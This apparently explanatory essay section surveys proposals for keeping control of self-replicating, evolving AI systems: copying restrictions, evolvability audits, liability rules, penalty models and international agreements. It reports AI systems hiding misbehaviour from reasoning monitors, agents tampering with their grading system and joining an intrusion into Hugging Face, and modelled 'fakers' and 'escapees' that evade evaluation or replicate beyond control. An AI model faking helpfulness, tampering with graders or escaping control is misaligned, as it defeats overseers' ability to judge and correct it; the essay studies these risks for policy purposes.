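In the last example, people stopped fraud from spreading by shutting down fraudulent agents two days sooner. Boudry, in Quillette, agrees with the biologists he criticises that the danger from evolving AI depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Most proposals for keeping control therefore either restrict copying or change which systems are worth copying. The most ambitious would restrain the competition.

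### Restricting who can copy AI systems

Müller and colleagues want people to keep central control over the replication of AI systems that could evolve, and to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material. In their survey of digital evolution experiments, selfish replication reliably led to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. If so, preventing a self-copying population from forming would be easier than correcting its members one by one. In their reply to Boudry, they add that AI companies disclose too little for anyone to predict with much confidence when the danger will arrive, which is a reason to set up controls early.

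They also argue that imperfect control selects for evasion. But imperfect control can still stop a population from growing. If each unauthorised system would otherwise leave 1.25 copies on average, blocking just over 20% of the copies brings the average below one. If each would leave ten, people need to block more than 90%. The same arithmetic applies to vaccination, which eliminated smallpox even though many people were never vaccinated. Evasion raises the share that people have to block, so controls are most likely to work while the systems are still bad at evading them.

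Open-weight models are the main difficulty, because nobody can recall the files that people have downloaded. People would have to control the computers that run the models instead. Large models need expensive chips, and the owners of data centres could ask customers what they are running. These checks would do little about small models that run on a laptop, or about data centres in countries that don't require them.

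Central control also has drawbacks. Open weights let outside researchers inspect and repair models, and they give more people a say in which systems to breed. If only a few companies could copy AI systems, those companies would do most of the selecting. A ban on systems copying themselves without a person's approval would do much less harm than a ban on all copying, because people decided to make nearly all of the models on Hugging Face.

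### Measuring whether a system can evolve

Regulators would need some way to tell which systems such a rule covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole agent set-up as well as the model. It would look for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist, so that later versions can inherit them.
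- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or an agent's rewriting of its own instructions.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, users' engagement, profit or success in avoiding shutdown.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or a robot.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an agent revised its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. A test of the model's weights before that run would have missed most of these changes.

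The cryptocurrency agents of Spore.fun would have met all five criteria. An ordinary coding assistant could also meet them, even though a person still decides whether to use it again. It may start helper agents, save notes for later sessions, rewrite those notes and run commands on a computer, while its users keep whichever set-ups work best. The assessment would therefore be more useful if it also measured how many lasting copies a system makes without anyone's approval.

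Rana and Singh would also set conditions for releasing powerful agents. An agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in an isolated environment, with independent logs of its riskier actions, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. These conditions are clear enough to enforce, but revoking a signature stops an agent only on computers that check signatures.

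Their most useful proposal may be that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and deployment settings. If developers also recorded the number of copies, auditors could use the Price equation to separate selection from changes in transmission. For example, if pushy sales agents became more common, auditors could tell whether customers were choosing them or developers' edits were making every agent pushier. The two causes would need different remedies.

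Such records could also help test whether selection for intelligence erodes human control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns it may. Developers would record each version's benchmark scores and shutdown test results. If the shutdown results got worse as the benchmark scores improved, regulators would have an early warning. But the records would miss any distillation that a developer chose not to report, and a capable model might recognise the tests.

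### Making hidden harm expensive

Regulators can also let developers and customers decide which agents to copy, but change what they gain from copying them. Suppose a misleading sales pitch earns a company $10 and costs the customer $30, and one victim in ten finds out and claims compensation. If the company only has to repay the $30, it pays $3 per pitch on average and still profits. To remove the profit, a court would have to award at least $100 for each successful claim. Small companies might go bankrupt before paying, and nobody can sue an agent without an owner, so regulators might also need to require insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the agents they cover.

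Compulsory standards protect careful developers from being undercut, because their rivals have to pay for the same tests. But developers then select models that pass the tests, and those models may not be safe. Purchasing rules could change the market without a new law. They might work especially well in AI, where a small share of business customers supplies most of the revenue, but those customers would have to care about harm to other people. The arithmetic market showed that changing a payment rule can transform a population of agents, for better or worse.

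Harsher penalties do not always help. In their model of coexistence between people and AI, Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI system. Self-directed systems devote all their resources to their own replication, while helpful systems give up some replication to benefit people. Fakers are self-directed but give up some replication to look helpful, and escapees give up some to replicate beyond human control. In one example, helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the helpful and self-directed systems. As a penalty, they reduce the number of copies of any system they judge to be self-directed.

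The table shows how many copies each kind leaves, relative to a self-directed system without a penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faker | Escapee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A 10% penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. A 90% penalty makes faking the best strategy, because evaluators wrongly punish some helpful systems while fakers always pass. Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, helpful systems would do best at any penalty above about 11%. Better evaluation can therefore achieve more than harsher punishment. Large fines can make up for rare checks, as they could in the arithmetic market, but only if they seldom fall on honest systems.

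Lo and Zhao cite two cases in which AI systems responded to evaluation in unwanted ways. In 2025 Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In 2026 OpenAI ran a test with roughly 1,200 agents, many of which tried to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems. The first case is direct evidence that penalising misbehaviour can train models to hide it. The second shows that agents may attack the system that grades them, but not that a heavy penalty caused the attack.

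### When people and AI can both survive

Penalties work only while people can enforce them. Lo and Zhao therefore also ask what could keep AI systems helpful once people no longer control their replication. In the model, people can still favour helpful systems when they restore AI after a breakdown. If they offer no other reward, natural selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful behaviour is:

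f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a breakdown in each AI generation, and c is the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they judge. The lineage's own capacity to restore its systems is a, and people's capacity is h. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours systems that don't help at all.

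The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second term lowers that value because people restore some self-directed systems by mistake, and the third lowers it further because the lineage can restore some systems itself. If breakdowns occur in 2% of generations and helping carries a 10% disadvantage, selection favours at most 20% helpful behaviour when people judge perfectly and the lineage cannot repair itself. If people judge correctly 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. If the lineage also has a tenth of people's capacity for repair, the share falls to about 4%.

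The insurance has value only because systems with the same weights and infrastructure can fail together. If a tenth of the instances failed in every round of the earlier ten-round example, instead of all failing in one round, a self-directed lineage would grow about 377-fold and a helpful one about 36-fold. No mixture of the two would do better than pure self-direction. A company that made its AI more reliable by spreading it across independent data centres could therefore weaken one of the pressures that favour helpfulness.

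Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it down, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If a helpful system does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, at least a third of AI activity must be helpful for people to survive in the long run. In the example above, selection favours at most a fifth. AI could therefore remain partly helpful while the human population shrank to nothing, provided that AI could repair itself well enough to keep outgrowing people without their help.

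Chance can also decide the outcome. In another version, a larger human population can restore more AI systems, which strengthens selection for helpfulness. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different breakdowns. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to ensure people survived. AI had five breakdowns during the first human generation in one run that ended well for people, but only one in a run that ended badly. In the second run, AI became abundant before it was helpful enough.

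Helpfulness imposed by people can disappear after their control ends. If people then treat all systems alike, helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in each human one, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. The decline is much slower if people can still recognise and favour helpful systems. In three simulations of this case, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 87% during the first human generation, although selection was moving it towards long-run levels between 20% and 48%. A few decades of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that AI would stay helpful.

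Lo and Zhao assume that an AI system which devotes everything to its own growth harms people, so their model may be too pessimistic about AI that grows by selling useful services. They also model the habit of judging AI systems as an inherited trait that spreads if it helps people have more children. Institutions can change much faster than such a trait can spread, and a government could pay evaluators out of taxes instead of relying on volunteers. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

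### Restraining competition

Hendrycks wants companies and countries that develop dangerous AI to cooperate in reducing competitive pressure, so that managers can be careful without fearing that they will lose business to a less careful rival. He also sees promise in institutions in which cooperative AI systems band together to stop any one system from dominating, much as some groups of hunter-gatherers restrain a would-be bully. But each member of any such agreement may gain by breaking it while the others comply.

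Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* points out that groups have sometimes solved this problem without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for the first day and then each moved along one spot a day, so everyone eventually got the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated successfully to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

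A fisher who cheated in Alanya had to enter someone else's spot, where the rightful user would probably notice. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model would do so on its own computers, so its rivals would need a way to inspect them. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write harmless-looking software that would secretly help one side cheat in nuclear disarmament inspections. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material register as a weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. AI companies would have similar reasons to distrust inspection software that a rival had helped write.

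Under another proposal, originally made for climate treaties, countries would deposit money in advance and lose it if they broke the agreement. That could deter violations that others can detect, but only if the deposit is worth more than the advantage from cheating. A country that expected a decisive military lead from AI might be willing to lose a very large deposit.

A world government could enforce the rules without relying on its members' good faith, but it might be more dangerous than the competition it ended. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its citizens would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. It would also escape the competition between states that sometimes removes bad governments. Hendrycks's alliances of AI systems raise a similar worry, since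 systems strong enough to restrain every other AI might also be strong enough to restrain people. A treaty that only banned self-replicating agents would give less protection but also concentrate much less power.

### A future that nobody chose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that global control might be necessary anyway. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined human minds that run as software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they find it cheaper to hand their mental tasks one by one to specialised programs, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but give up play, art and friendship because minds that only work can make more copies. In both cases, evolution would keep producing complexity and intelligence, but it would have eliminated most of what makes life worth living.

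Even a small disadvantage would make leisure rare. Suppose half of the minds enjoy leisure, and this reduces their numbers by 1% relative to the rest in each generation. After 1,000 generations, only about one mind in 23,000 would enjoy it. Leisure might survive if it had some use, as a peacock's tail does by showing the bird's health. But Bostrom doubted that such displays would last, because software minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities.

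His remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. It could tax minds that do nothing but work and subsidise those that live well, which would change what evolution favours without ending all competition. In the example, the subsidy would have to offset a disadvantage of only 1%. But the policy would have to apply everywhere, because minds in an untaxed region would eventually outnumber the rest.

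Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Most people would probably not have chosen to end the hunter-gatherer way of life, but nobody could make that choice for the whole world. Under this definition, the result need not be bad, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as a market within a social order they have chosen, does not count.

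Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent such a future. A world government could forbid advantageous practices that people do not want, or states could do the same by cooperating strongly. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. The most isolated hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had this kind of protection until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. Some writers think the distances of space might one day protect communities in the same way.

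If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, its probability must be at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have failed. With invented failure probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the product is 21%. A 10% chance that people go extinct or lose power to AI before then would lower it to about 19%. The formula gives a minimum because a world government that could stop competition might choose not to. To get a product below 5%, someone who thought the three conditions equally likely would have to give each more than a 63% chance of arising once the earlier ones had failed.

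The weakest step is the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. Assadi himself observes that disadvantageous practices are common today, such as many countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. He suspects that people can sustain such practices because they are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate them. Both protections would disappear if growth and invention stopped. With AI, the second could weaken much sooner, because many generations of AI systems might pass between major technological changes.

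AI could also make it easier for people to choose their future. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could preserve a society's values indefinitely, since they do not age and people could reset them if their goals drifted. But he would count this as humanity choosing its future even if only a small group had set the goals, so a future chosen in his sense could be one that most people would reject.

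He also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem, because the more strongly competition shapes history, the less reason we have to expect deliberate decisions to change its course. This doubt is weaker for AI today than it was for early farming, because a few companies and governments still decide whether to build and release the most powerful models.
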